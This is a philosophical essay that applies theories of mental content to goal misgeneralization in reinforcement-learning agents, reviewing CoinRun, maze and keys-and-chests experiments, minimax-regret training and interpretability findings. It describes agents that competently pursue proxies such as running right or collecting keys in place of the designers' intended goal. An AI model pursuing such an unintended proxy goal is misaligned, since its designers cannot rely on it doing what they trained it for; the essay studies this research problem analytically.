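Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases content on an animal's likely future instead of its past. He argues that backward-looking theories have to trade determinate content against the possibility of error. His main target is Dretske, who holds that a signal's content depends on what it indicated while the animal was learning.

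Let *P*(F | N) be the probability that a feature F is present when the signal N occurs. If N indicates F only when this probability is 1, few features will qualify. But then the signal could never be wrong during learning, and real animals make mistakes while they learn. If a lower probability is enough, the signal can be wrong. But a bird's signal might then indicate houseflies, flies, prey and specks, each to a different degree, and nothing would determine which of these it is about. Dretske warned that without a determinate function, we can always excuse a system's errors by changing what it was supposed to indicate.

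The charge is fair to theories based on correlation, and if anything it understates the problem for the strict version. When two features always occur together during learning, both have a probability of 1, so even perfect correlation doesn't determine a single content. The charge is less convincing against Millikan, because she derives content from what explains success rather than from the strength of a correlation. Her theory readily allows for error, but its weakness is that the list of conditions for success keeps growing.

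Buckner's own theory applies to animals that predict what they will sense next and revise their representations when the predictions fail. For example, an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects, from past experience, to hear quacking. When it hears none, it may start to give more weight to quacking and less to shape. Revisions that reduce later errors tend to last, while bad ones lead to more errors and further revision. Over time, the representation settles on features that reliably go together, often because they belong to a natural kind such as ducks.

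On this theory, the content of a representation is the property that it would systematically tend to indicate better if the animal revised it through learning. Which property that is depends on the animal's environment and on its learning process working properly. To detect an error, the animal only compares what it expected to sense with what it senses now. It doesn't need to know beforehand what its representation will come to mean, so the theory isn't circular in this way.

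When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". If her concept covered everything she couldn't yet tell from a cat, she made no mistake. Buckner thinks the concept was about cats, because she was very likely to learn the difference. The concept might instead have developed into one of tigers, or split in two, so he says content depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely. He accepts that some concepts may be midway between two kinds.

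### Frogs that learn and frogs that don't

If a frog would keep snapping at pellets no matter how many it swallowed, its signal has no content of this kind. Buckner allows that natural selection may give the signal a simpler kind of content. But his theory doesn't settle whether that simpler content is about specks or food, so the old dispute remains.

Bergman's imaginary frog is different because it learns to use the pop of the gun. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it meets 100 specks, of which 70 are food and 30 are pellets. At first, all 100 set off its signal. Then it learns to ignore specks that follow a pop, which come to 20 of the pellets:

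| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that occur at food | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Specks that set off the signal | 100 of 100 (100%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Learning has made the signal a better sign of food and a worse detector of specks. If further learning would continue in this direction, Buckner's theory implies that the signal is about food, or something close to it, and already was when the frog was still snapping at every pellet. Those early snaps were therefore mistakes, even though nothing in the frog was broken.

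But "something close to food" still covers several possibilities. The frog corrects itself because pellets feel hard, so it might be learning to find soft things. If everything soft in the pond is edible, no prediction error will distinguish softness from edibility. Buckner expects this, because the brain model he uses saves resources by merging things that predict the same outcomes. He quotes William James's suggestion that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would probably not tell coldness from wetness. Looking ahead therefore helps only if the features are likely to occur separately while the animal can still learn, and it helps little with an agent whose learning stops when training ends.

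Buckner's best evidence that the theory can guide research comes from an experiment on ravens he published with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber in 2016. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching. In earlier experiments the ravens could see the other bird, so sceptics could say the ravens were responding to the direction of its gaze and had no concept of seeing. In the new experiment, ravens first learned to look through a peephole to find food that an experimenter had hidden. They then hid their own food beside a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a visible raven was watching, not as they did when the window was fully covered.

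Buckner infers that the ravens' representation had been about seeing all along. The result is good evidence that ravens can connect a new cue with being watched, though some sceptics still reject that reading. His claim about what the representation meant before the peephole training depends more on his theory. Someone who shares Schulte's doubt about the frog could say the training changed the content.

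The theory also rules out permanent error. Buckner won't attribute content that goes beyond what an animal could learn to tell apart. The imaginary kimu, who can't detect the predators they avoid, therefore have no state about those predators unless they could learn to recognise them. But Angela Mendelovici, whose argument Papic reviews, thinks a creature could reliably misrepresent things. Colour may be an example. Strawberries look red to us, but some philosophers think nothing has the colours we see. If they are right, we couldn't learn to track redness any better, and Buckner would have to say that our experience was never about redness.

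The theory also still depends on history. Content depends on how the animal's learning would proceed if it were working properly, and teleosemanticists explain "working properly" by past selection. The prediction errors also come from simpler signals, whose own contents come from evolution or earlier learning. If those contents are indeterminate, what the animal got wrong may be indeterminate too.

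## What do trained agents do when the coin and the level end are separated?

Anyone with a video game's code can move its coin, whereas nobody can separate specks from flies in the ponds where frogs evolved. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, in what they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. An agent that falls into the first pit it meets shows a failure of capability instead.

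### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Along with the agent's policy, the algorithm trains a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward is still to come, which it uses to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and let the agent play without further training.

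The agent generally ran past the coin but still avoided enemies and obstacles, and agents trained from other random starting points did the same.

Langosco and colleagues report how often the agent missed the coin only in a graph, but Stuart Armstrong's group at Aligned AI repeated the *CoinRun* training and gives exact figures. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. It missed the coin in the other 41 per cent or so, which includes levels where it died or got stuck. The 59 per cent is weak evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin, because a policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got 55.50 per cent of the coins, many of which lie on the way. Armstrong's group thinks the trained agent's small advantage may just come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained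 agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The coin may have had some influence, though. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. Skill at avoiding monsters doesn't obviously explain this difference, since an agent that couldn't see the coin could be just as skilful. The two groups' rates also differ considerably. According to Armstrong's group, a co-author of the earlier paper confirmed that the two papers use different baselines.

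### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin moved in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it in more levels had a larger effect. In a comment on an earlier online account of the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), adamShimi read the graph as showing that moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often, and wondered whether a few moved coins teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it becomes competent at anything more complicated.

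The 2 per cent probably overstates how much correction the agent needed. If a policy that only moves right gets over half of randomly placed coins, many of the altered levels still rewarded running right. Perhaps only about one training level in a hundred penalised the agent for ignoring the coin.

Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and then varied the range of positions where the coin could appear in training. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. It had never seen a coin in the first four-fifths, so it can't have learned a separate response for each position. Training with small separations between the coin and the end was enough to make the agent follow the coin when the two were much farther apart.

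This doesn't work equally well in every game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a mouse has to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region around the corner, making the region larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in other parts of the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

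### Yellow gems and surplus keys

Both of these experiments separate a position from an object. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues separated two visual features, colour and shape. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In a version described in the 2021 account, an agent trained on yellow gems almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

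It is less clear that these agents made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues say only that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. A designer who wanted the agent to collect yellow objects would have been pleased with it. So whether an agent has misgeneralized depends on what the designer intended as well as on what the agent does, and the training reward didn't specify whether the agent should prefer red lines or yellow gems.

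In the keys-and-chests game, one feature is a means to the other. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and it gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it has.

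Keys and chests didn't perfectly coincide in training, since a key could go unused and a chest could stay shut. The agent's preference for keys therefore can't be explained by training levels never separating the two. Collecting keys worked well as long as chests were plentiful, much as climbing to higher ground worked well for Neander's antelopes as long as the better pasture was there.

### The policy and the value estimate disagree

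So far, "get to the end" could mean that the agent is trying to move right, to reach the end of the level, or to reach the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues separated some of these goals by making the wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This is strong evidence that the policy wasn't aiming for the wall.

The value estimate, by contrast, was typically highest just before the agent passed through the wall, at the place where the coin would have been in training. Langosco and colleagues also compared the estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

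The policy and the value estimate share most of one network and were trained on the same rewards, but they responded to different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimate would conclude that it wanted to be next to the wall, and would wrongly predict what it does there. The policy doesn't use the value estimate to choose actions, so the two don't have to match once training has stopped.

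In the 2021 account, jbkjr and Langosco also tried to find out how the network detects coins. Jacob Hilton and others had examined an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun and found a feature that seemed to detect coins and a value estimate that seemed to rise in response to them. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and no single feature clearly stood for coins. Several features responded to coins together with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground.

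Hilton pointed out in a comment that the game has two versions that look slightly different. Only the original has grey squares in the top left of the screen. The network had trained on the original, but the levels with moved coins came from the later version. So the test changed the look of the game as well as the coin's position, and either change might have affected the features.

This weakens the analysis of the network more than the main result. The 2022 paper used the later version for its games throughout, and Hilton himself had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He also raised the harder question of why the coin lost influence. The early part of the network might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, so that the agent doesn't detect it, or the later part might give less weight to that response, so that the agent detects the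 coin but doesn't pursue it. He expected a mixture of both.

### How rare the separating levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, investigated how many training levels have to separate the features. They consider an intended goal, such as getting the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as getting to the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy does significantly worse at the intended goal, as in most mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

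Ordinary training tries to maximise the average reward, so rare levels have little influence on it. Suppose an agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 whenever the cheese is there and 0 whenever it isn't, while a perfect agent always scores 1:

| Share of levels that are distinguishing | Average shortfall of the corner-seeking agent | Its shortfall in the worst level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
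| 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |

Training never finds a perfect policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the corner-seeking agent is good enough in the last two rows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error allowed in training, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but still pursues the proxy afterwards. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

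The last column suggests a remedy called minimax-regret training. Regret is the gap between an agent's expected score in a level and the best possible score there. An adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those to make its highest regret as low as possible. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with cheese away from the corner until the agent stops ignoring it. With an ideal adversary and training to within a small error, the agent would do nearly as well as possible by the intended goal on any mixture of the available levels.

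Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations. One keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random changes to the stored levels to produce similar ones. They compared these with ordinary training in three simple grid games, using shares of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10:

| Game | Intended goal and proxy | Share that ordinary training needed |
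|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | the cheese; the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | the cheese; the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | opening chests; collecting keys | about 10% |

Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough in CoinRun, so the share an agent needs varies between games. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent, and some with less. They did so by making the rare levels a much larger share of the agent's training than of the original supply. The best combination, edited levels with an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

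That exact calculation came from a program that solved each maze, which wouldn't be possible for most real tasks. The practical alternative takes the best score the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. In keys and chests, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one there and still opens one. Its true regret is two chests, but the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary has no reason to pick that level.

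Regret-based methods can also fail when distinguishing levels are extremely rare, because the adversary can't store a level it has never come across. If there are none, these methods can succeed only if the adversary's edits can create some. For this extreme case, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training environment, then a training process that might return any highly capable agent that is optimal in those environments might return one that pursues the wrong goal. To exclude that agent, a designer needs either an environment that separates the goals or some reason to think the training process favours the right one.

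Minimax-regret training also relies on the reward being correct in the levels the adversary picks. This is easy to ensure when the goal is to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may misspecify rewards for such unusual situations because they did not anticipate them.

### Keeping two candidate goals open

Armstrong's group tried to solve the CoinRun problem without any reward from levels that separate the coin and the end. Their algorithm, ACE, first learned which situations brought a reward in ordinary training levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins and compared the data from them with the earlier data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin.

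A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate functions. For a second agent, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right function. The agent then trained on that function for 100,000 time steps in levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
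| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is good evidence that the algorithm changed what the agent pursues, and that a learner can identify an ambiguity in its own rewards before anyone resolves it.

But the paper's title goes too far in claiming to solve goal misgeneralization. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't compare it with an agent rewarded from the start for getting moved coins. Armstrong's group measured its own results, and others can't easily check them because ACE is proprietary. The ACE agents also had experience of levels with moved coins, while the standard agent had none. The single human choice was so informative because the algorithm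 had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was right.

### How far the agent will go out of its way

A choice between the coin and the end shows which of them wins, but the loser may still have some influence. A detour test can measure it. The experimenter puts the two features in different places and varies how far out of its way the agent has to go to reach one of them. These invented figures show how often three agents on their way to the end would turn aside for a coin:

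| Length of the detour | Agent that pursues only the end | Agent that pursues only the coin | Agent drawn to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 steps | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 40 steps | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The test counts detours rather than coins because any of these agents will pick up a coin that lies directly in its path. In Langosco and colleagues' training, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by only 0.1 per cent, so a 40-step detour would reduce the coin's value by about 4 per cent. If the reduction were much larger, even an agent that only wanted the coin might hesitate. The test works best if the game continues after the agent reaches one of the features, but in CoinRun taking the coin stops play, so an agent drawn to both has to give up reaching the end of the level to take the coin.

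*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a measured detour test. It studied one of the maze networks from the 2022 experiments, which had trained with the cheese in random squares of a five-by-five region at the top right. The paper tested the network in thousands of mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the route to it branched off from the route to the corner. The network got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In others it headed for the corner instead, and in a few it did neither.

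They then tried to predict the network's choice from three distances. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and when it was close to the branching point, both in steps and in a straight line. A statistical model using these distances predicted 82.4 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". In one pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, the network was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer.

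The straight-line distance should be irrelevant to an efficient cheese-seeker, which would care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer from its effect that seeing the cheese nearby activates pursuit. This inference is less secure than the rest, since the model's accuracy fell only to 81.7 per cent without that distance. The effect was also missing in some of the networks trained with larger or smaller regions, and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about it in an appendix. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered much more, as accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it.

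Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Its choices are evidence against it seeking only the cheese or only the corner. But they also fit a single goal that gives some weight to cheese and some to being near the corner, and the statistical model adds up weighted distances in much this way. The two accounts may be different descriptions of the same choices.

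### Looking for the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also examined how the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, each a coarse map of the maze. They found that 11 of these had high values where the cheese was. To test whether these 11 grids affect behaviour, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the branching point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the grids affect the network's moves mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

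Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track where the cheese is.

These results help with the question Hilton raised. The grids marked the cheese even in places where it had never been during training, and the maze network still sometimes went to the corner. So a failure to detect the cheese can't be the only reason the network ignored it.

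Mini and colleagues call the grids goal representations, but a map of where the cheese is isn't necessarily a goal, since an agent that avoided cheese would need the same map. They also measured how the cheese changes the network's activity and subtracted that change, and the mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese weren't there. We would expect this whether the subtraction made the mouse blind to the cheese or indifferent to it. But a high value at a location on one of the grids also tends to draw the mouse there, so it may both indicate a location and direct behavior, as the frog's signal might.

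A more recent approach is to train policies that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about the squares around it. In training, the target was always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava was always in the same place. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had learned a solution for this one arrangement, and it got stuck when they moved the target or the lava. They call this goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition it looks more like a capability failure. Still, the example shows that reading a policy can reveal a problem before testing does, at least when the policy is small enough to read.

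### Do the choices form a consistent pattern?

There is little point in attributing a goal to an agent that behaves erratically in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger test of whether agents behave consistently. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. Afterwards, they ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

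They asked whether one score per object could explain an agent's choices. On their model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, it should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young calculated scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

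The agents in this analysis had seen only one object at a time during training, so they had never been rewarded for choosing consistently between these objects. Shape usually mattered more to them than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred colour. The agents often still preferred features from the first stage of training after the second stage, even if those features were no longer rewarded. Two agents trained on the same objects in a different order could end up with different preferences.

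Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone. They fitted it to agents trained on one object, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects better than the alternatives they tried. Brown and Young used the same type of network and the same algorithm for all 298 agents in the full study, and ran each training sequence from only one random starting point. The regularities may not carry over to other kinds of agent.

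### What the choices leave open

These experiments show how agents tend to behave in the situations that the researchers tried. The CoinRun agent moves right when the coin is elsewhere, and it keeps moving right when it can pass through the wall. We learn much more from these results than we could from the training levels, but they don't single out one goal.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization makes the limit clear. It compares two explanations of a run τ, meaning everything the agent saw and did. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other treats it as a device with fixed responses and no goal. If the goal-directed explanation fits better on average and the agent scores badly by the intended reward, then the agent has misgeneralized. The probability of each candidate goal, given the run, is then proportional to

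*P*(τ | *R*) × *P*(*R*)

where *P*(*R*) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. If two goals make a run equally probable, the first factor is the same for both, and the run leaves their relative plausibility exactly as it was. A thousand more runs of the same kind won't help either. Only a situation where the two goals predict different behaviour can change the balance.

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on paths they constructed in a small grid. It correctly classified a path to the target's old position as goal-directed and random wandering as not. They didn't apply the calculation to the CoinRun agent because it quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be. Whether an agent that still gets 59 per cent of the coins counts as misgeneralizing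 therefore depends on what one considers low.

Langosco and colleagues describe the keys-and-chests agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on the 2021 account, adamShimi suggested that the objective might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The agent would pick up useless keys in either case, so we would have to watch what it does after it gets the last key to tell the two descriptions apart.

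## What was the coin-trained agent selected for, and is that its goal?

Moving the coin showed what the trained agent does. A teleosemanticist would also ask which effect of that behaviour led training to favour it. We can only infer what caused the success of a frog's ancestors, but a programmer wrote down what causes a reward in CoinRun, so the causal test that distinguishes a heart's pumping from its thumping has a definite result here.

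### What caused the reward

The program rewards contact with the coin and doesn't check whether the character has reached the end of the level. It would have rewarded the agent for touching a coin halfway along, but not for reaching the end of a level with no coin, though neither situation came up in training. So there was selection for touching the coin, but only selection of reaching the end, which went along with it in training. Reaching the wall behind the coin didn't help either, because touching the coin ended the level first.

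Running right is harder to dismiss, because it contributed to the reward just as detecting specks contributed to the frog's meals. Running right was a means of touching coins, but knowing the order of these stages doesn't tell us which one is the goal.

Even the wall may have helped the agent, as a landmark. Langosco and colleagues traced which parts of the screen most affected the value estimate near the end of a level, and report that the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. If the policy also used the wall to steer, doing so helped the agent reach coins, and training selected for it too.

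### How the theories judge a missed coin

Millikan, Neander and Buckner developed their theories mainly for living things, so applying them to a game-playing network takes some extrapolation.

On Millikan's theory, the agent's goal depends on why the mechanism that uses its inner states to choose actions survived training. It survived because the agent's actions led to coins. This makes the coin the natural candidate for the goal, and an agent that runs past a moved coin has failed to achieve it. But coins mattered to training only because they brought reward, so we still face the familiar difficulty of whether to stop the explanation at coins or continue to reward.

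Neander's theory covers perception, so it doesn't determine what the agent's goal is about. It does apply to the states that guide the agent's movements, and it implies that they are about visible features that the network was selected for responding to. If the network navigated mostly by the terrain, those states are about terrain, and they can all be correct even when the agent runs past a coin.

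Dennett would look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of the agent. Petersen adapts one of Dennett's examples to a machine that bends wire into paperclips. Nobody thinks an ordinary machine like this wants to make paperclips, because it makes none if the wire comes in crooked or the power fails. A machine that fetched more wire, protected its power supply and experimented with new designs would be a better candidate for having that goal. By this standard, the CoinRun agent is resourceful about moving right, since it gets past enemies and obstacles, but it does little to get a coin that isn't on its way. But if we interpret the agent by the job its designers gave it, as Dennett does with the vending machine in Panama, its goal is still the coin.

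Buckner's answer depends on what further training the agent gets. If it went on training in levels with moved coins, it would probably come to follow the coin, so ignoring the coin now could count as an error. More training in the original levels would not correct this behavior. And if the agent's designers have frozen its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), Buckner cannot appeal to future learning, because there won't be any.

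| Theory | What the goal or guiding state is about | Running past a moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer (Millikan) | The coin | Failure |
| Producer (Neander) | The visible features that guide movement; no verdict on the goal | No perceptual error if those features are present |
| Interpretive (Dennett) | Moving right, judged by conduct; the coin, judged by the designers' purpose | Success on the first reading, failure on the second |
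| Forward-looking (Buckner) | Whatever further learning would make it track | Error only if further learning would correct it |

### What the name assumes

The term "goal misgeneralization" fits the interpretation based on conduct, because it implies that the agent is successfully pursuing a goal other than the coin. On Millikan's theory, the agent still has the goal it was trained to have and is failing to achieve it. We might call its behaviour a failure of capability, or the result of a false belief about where coins are.

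Langosco and colleagues use "goal" only for behaviour that looks directed at something, but their descriptions of the agent suggest different goals. In their introduction, they say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" when the coin is somewhere else, which sounds like a perceptual mistake. In a caption, they say that the agent's goal of collecting coins fails to generalize, which implies that it had that goal during training. When they discuss the experiment itself, they say that the agent has learned to move right instead.

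We can avoid the choice with an older term, "reward-result gap," which Jan Leike and others used in 2018 for the difference between what a system was optimized for and what it appears to be optimizing. Langosco and colleagues object that some systems don't appear to be optimizing anything. That is a good reason to distinguish competent pursuit from breakdown, but we can do so without deciding whether what the agent competently pursues is its goal.

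### Two agents with the same weights

Suppose we train two agents, one rewarded for touching the coin and the other for reaching the end of the level. They start with the same weights and use the same training algorithm and random seed, the number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices. We build the levels so that touching the coin and reaching the end happen at the same moment. At that moment, each agent receives a reward of 10 and the level stops.

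Let θ₀ be the starting weights and θₖ the weights after *k* updates. Each update is a calculation *U* that depends on the current weights, what the agent has just seen and done, the rewards it received, and the random numbers drawn:

θₖ₊₁ = *U*(θₖ, experienceₖ, rewardsₖ, random numbersₖ)

We can then show that the two agents never diverge:

1. They have the same weights at the start.
2. If they have the same weights after *k* updates, they play the same levels, see the same pictures and take the same actions, because the seed fixes every random choice.
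3. In these levels the coin and the end always come together, so the agents get the same rewards at the same steps.
4. Everything that goes into *U* is therefore the same for both, and so are the weights that come out.

The weights match at the start and each update preserves the match, so they also match when training stops. No experiment is needed to show this, though anyone who ran one would have to make sure the hardware didn't introduce different rounding errors.

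The final agents have identical weights, so examining the weights could not reveal which agent was which. The agents will also behave identically in every situation, including ones that neither met in training. In a level with the coin halfway along, for example, they will make the same jumps if given the same random numbers, and either both take the coin or both leave it.

Yet the twins were trained differently. Touching the coin triggered the reward in the first agent's game, and reaching the end triggered it in the second's. Removing the coin from a training level would have made the reward unavailable to the first agent but not to the second. So by the causal test, the two were selected for different things. If an agent's goal is what its behaviour was selected for, the first twin's goal is to touch the coin and the second's is to reach the end. When both run past a moved coin and reach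 the end, only the second would then have achieved its goal.

The theories in the table don't all have this consequence. Millikan's does, if it takes the coin as the outcome that explains one twin's success and the end as the outcome that explains the other's. On Neander's theory, the twins' guiding states have the same content, because both networks responded to the same visible features, and she treats why a response succeeded as background. An interpreter who considers only the twins' conduct will also treat them alike. Buckner could distinguish them if each kept learning in its own game and the coin began to move, because they would then learn to follow different things, but he would have no reason to distinguish them if their learning had stopped.

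### Physical duplicates with different goals

A teleosemanticist can accept that the twins have different goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents of teleosemantic theories tend to agree that two beings can be physically identical and still differ in what their states refer to. Many other philosophers agree, partly because of an example from Hilary Putnam. He imagined a distant planet with a liquid that seems just like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. If someone on Earth and her double there both think "water is wet", and neither knows any chemistry, she is thinking about H₂O and her double about XYZ.

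Donald Davidson's Swampman is a harder case for historical theories. Colliding particles happen to form a perfect replica of Davidson, whose friends can't tell the two apart. Swampman has no history of selection, so on a teleological theory he has no beliefs or desires, which many people find absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman don't settle what content is, just as looking like water doesn't make XYZ water. Similarly, if a random computer fault happened to produce the twins' weights, the resulting network would run past the coin exactly as they do, but on a teleological theory it wouldn't be succeeding or failing at anything.

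Fodor objected more generally to classifying mental states by their history. Science explains events by their causes, he argued, so it should classify things by their causal powers, and perfect replicas have the same causal powers. His argument seems to apply directly to the twins. Teleosemanticists answer that biology is full of historical categories, such as species. A kidney that has lost the causal powers of a normal kidney is still a kidney.

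That answer supports historical categories in general, but this one still isn't very useful. If we know an animal is a frog, we can infer a lot about it, because frogs inherited many of the same features from their ancestors. But we can't infer anything about a twin's present features from which twin it is, because the difference in its training left no trace. Our twins also differ less than Putnam's. At home, the woman on Earth drinks H₂O and her double drinks XYZ, whereas both agents collect coins and reach the end in their training levels.

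A drawback of fixing goals by history in this way is that they don't predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose each twin is in a level where it can reach either the coin or the end, but not both. If we expect each to pursue its own goal, we expect them to do different things. They will do the same thing, so we must be wrong about at least one of them. We could blame the failure on a false belief, but we would then have to give the twins different beliefs as well as different goals, and we could assign those beliefs only after seeing what the twins did.

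A historical goal can still serve as a standard for judging behaviour. One twin's behaviour needs correcting when judged against its training, and the other's doesn't. But a historical goal doesn't help predict what an agent will do when the coin moves.

### What a desire is for

So far, we have treated the agent's goal much like the frog's signal. But a goal directs behaviour, and it isn't obvious that we should determine its content in the same way. Papineau's theory helps because it explains desires first and then derives the content of beliefs from them.

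In his chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau proposes that a desire is satisfied by the effect that its biological purpose is to produce. By this he means the effect for which some selection process favoured the desire, or the ability to form it. He prefers this to the simpler view that a desire is for whatever it brings about, which would make every unintended consequence part of what we want. The selection process can be individual learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar to get food, so the theory needs little extension to cover a trained agent.

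A belief is then true if the actions it leads to would satisfy the desires behind them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a desire for food and some belief send me to the fridge. Going there will get me food only if there is food in the fridge, so that is what I believe. By the same reasoning, what the coin agent believes depends on its goal. If it wants the coin, it runs right because it believes that the coin is to the right, which is false once the coin has moved behind the agent. If it wants to reach the end, it believes that the end is to the right, which is still true. Any indeterminacy in the agent's goal therefore makes its belief indeterminate too.

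Papineau's theory also doesn't clearly favour the coin over running right. He argued that a desire for food is about eating because eating is the desire's "specific function", its immediate effect as part of a larger system. In the agent, the network's commands cause movement, which leads to coins and then reward. Moving right is a more immediate effect than touching the coin, and sending the command is more immediate still. To favour the coin, we would need a way of dividing the agent into parts that gives one of them the job of getting coins.

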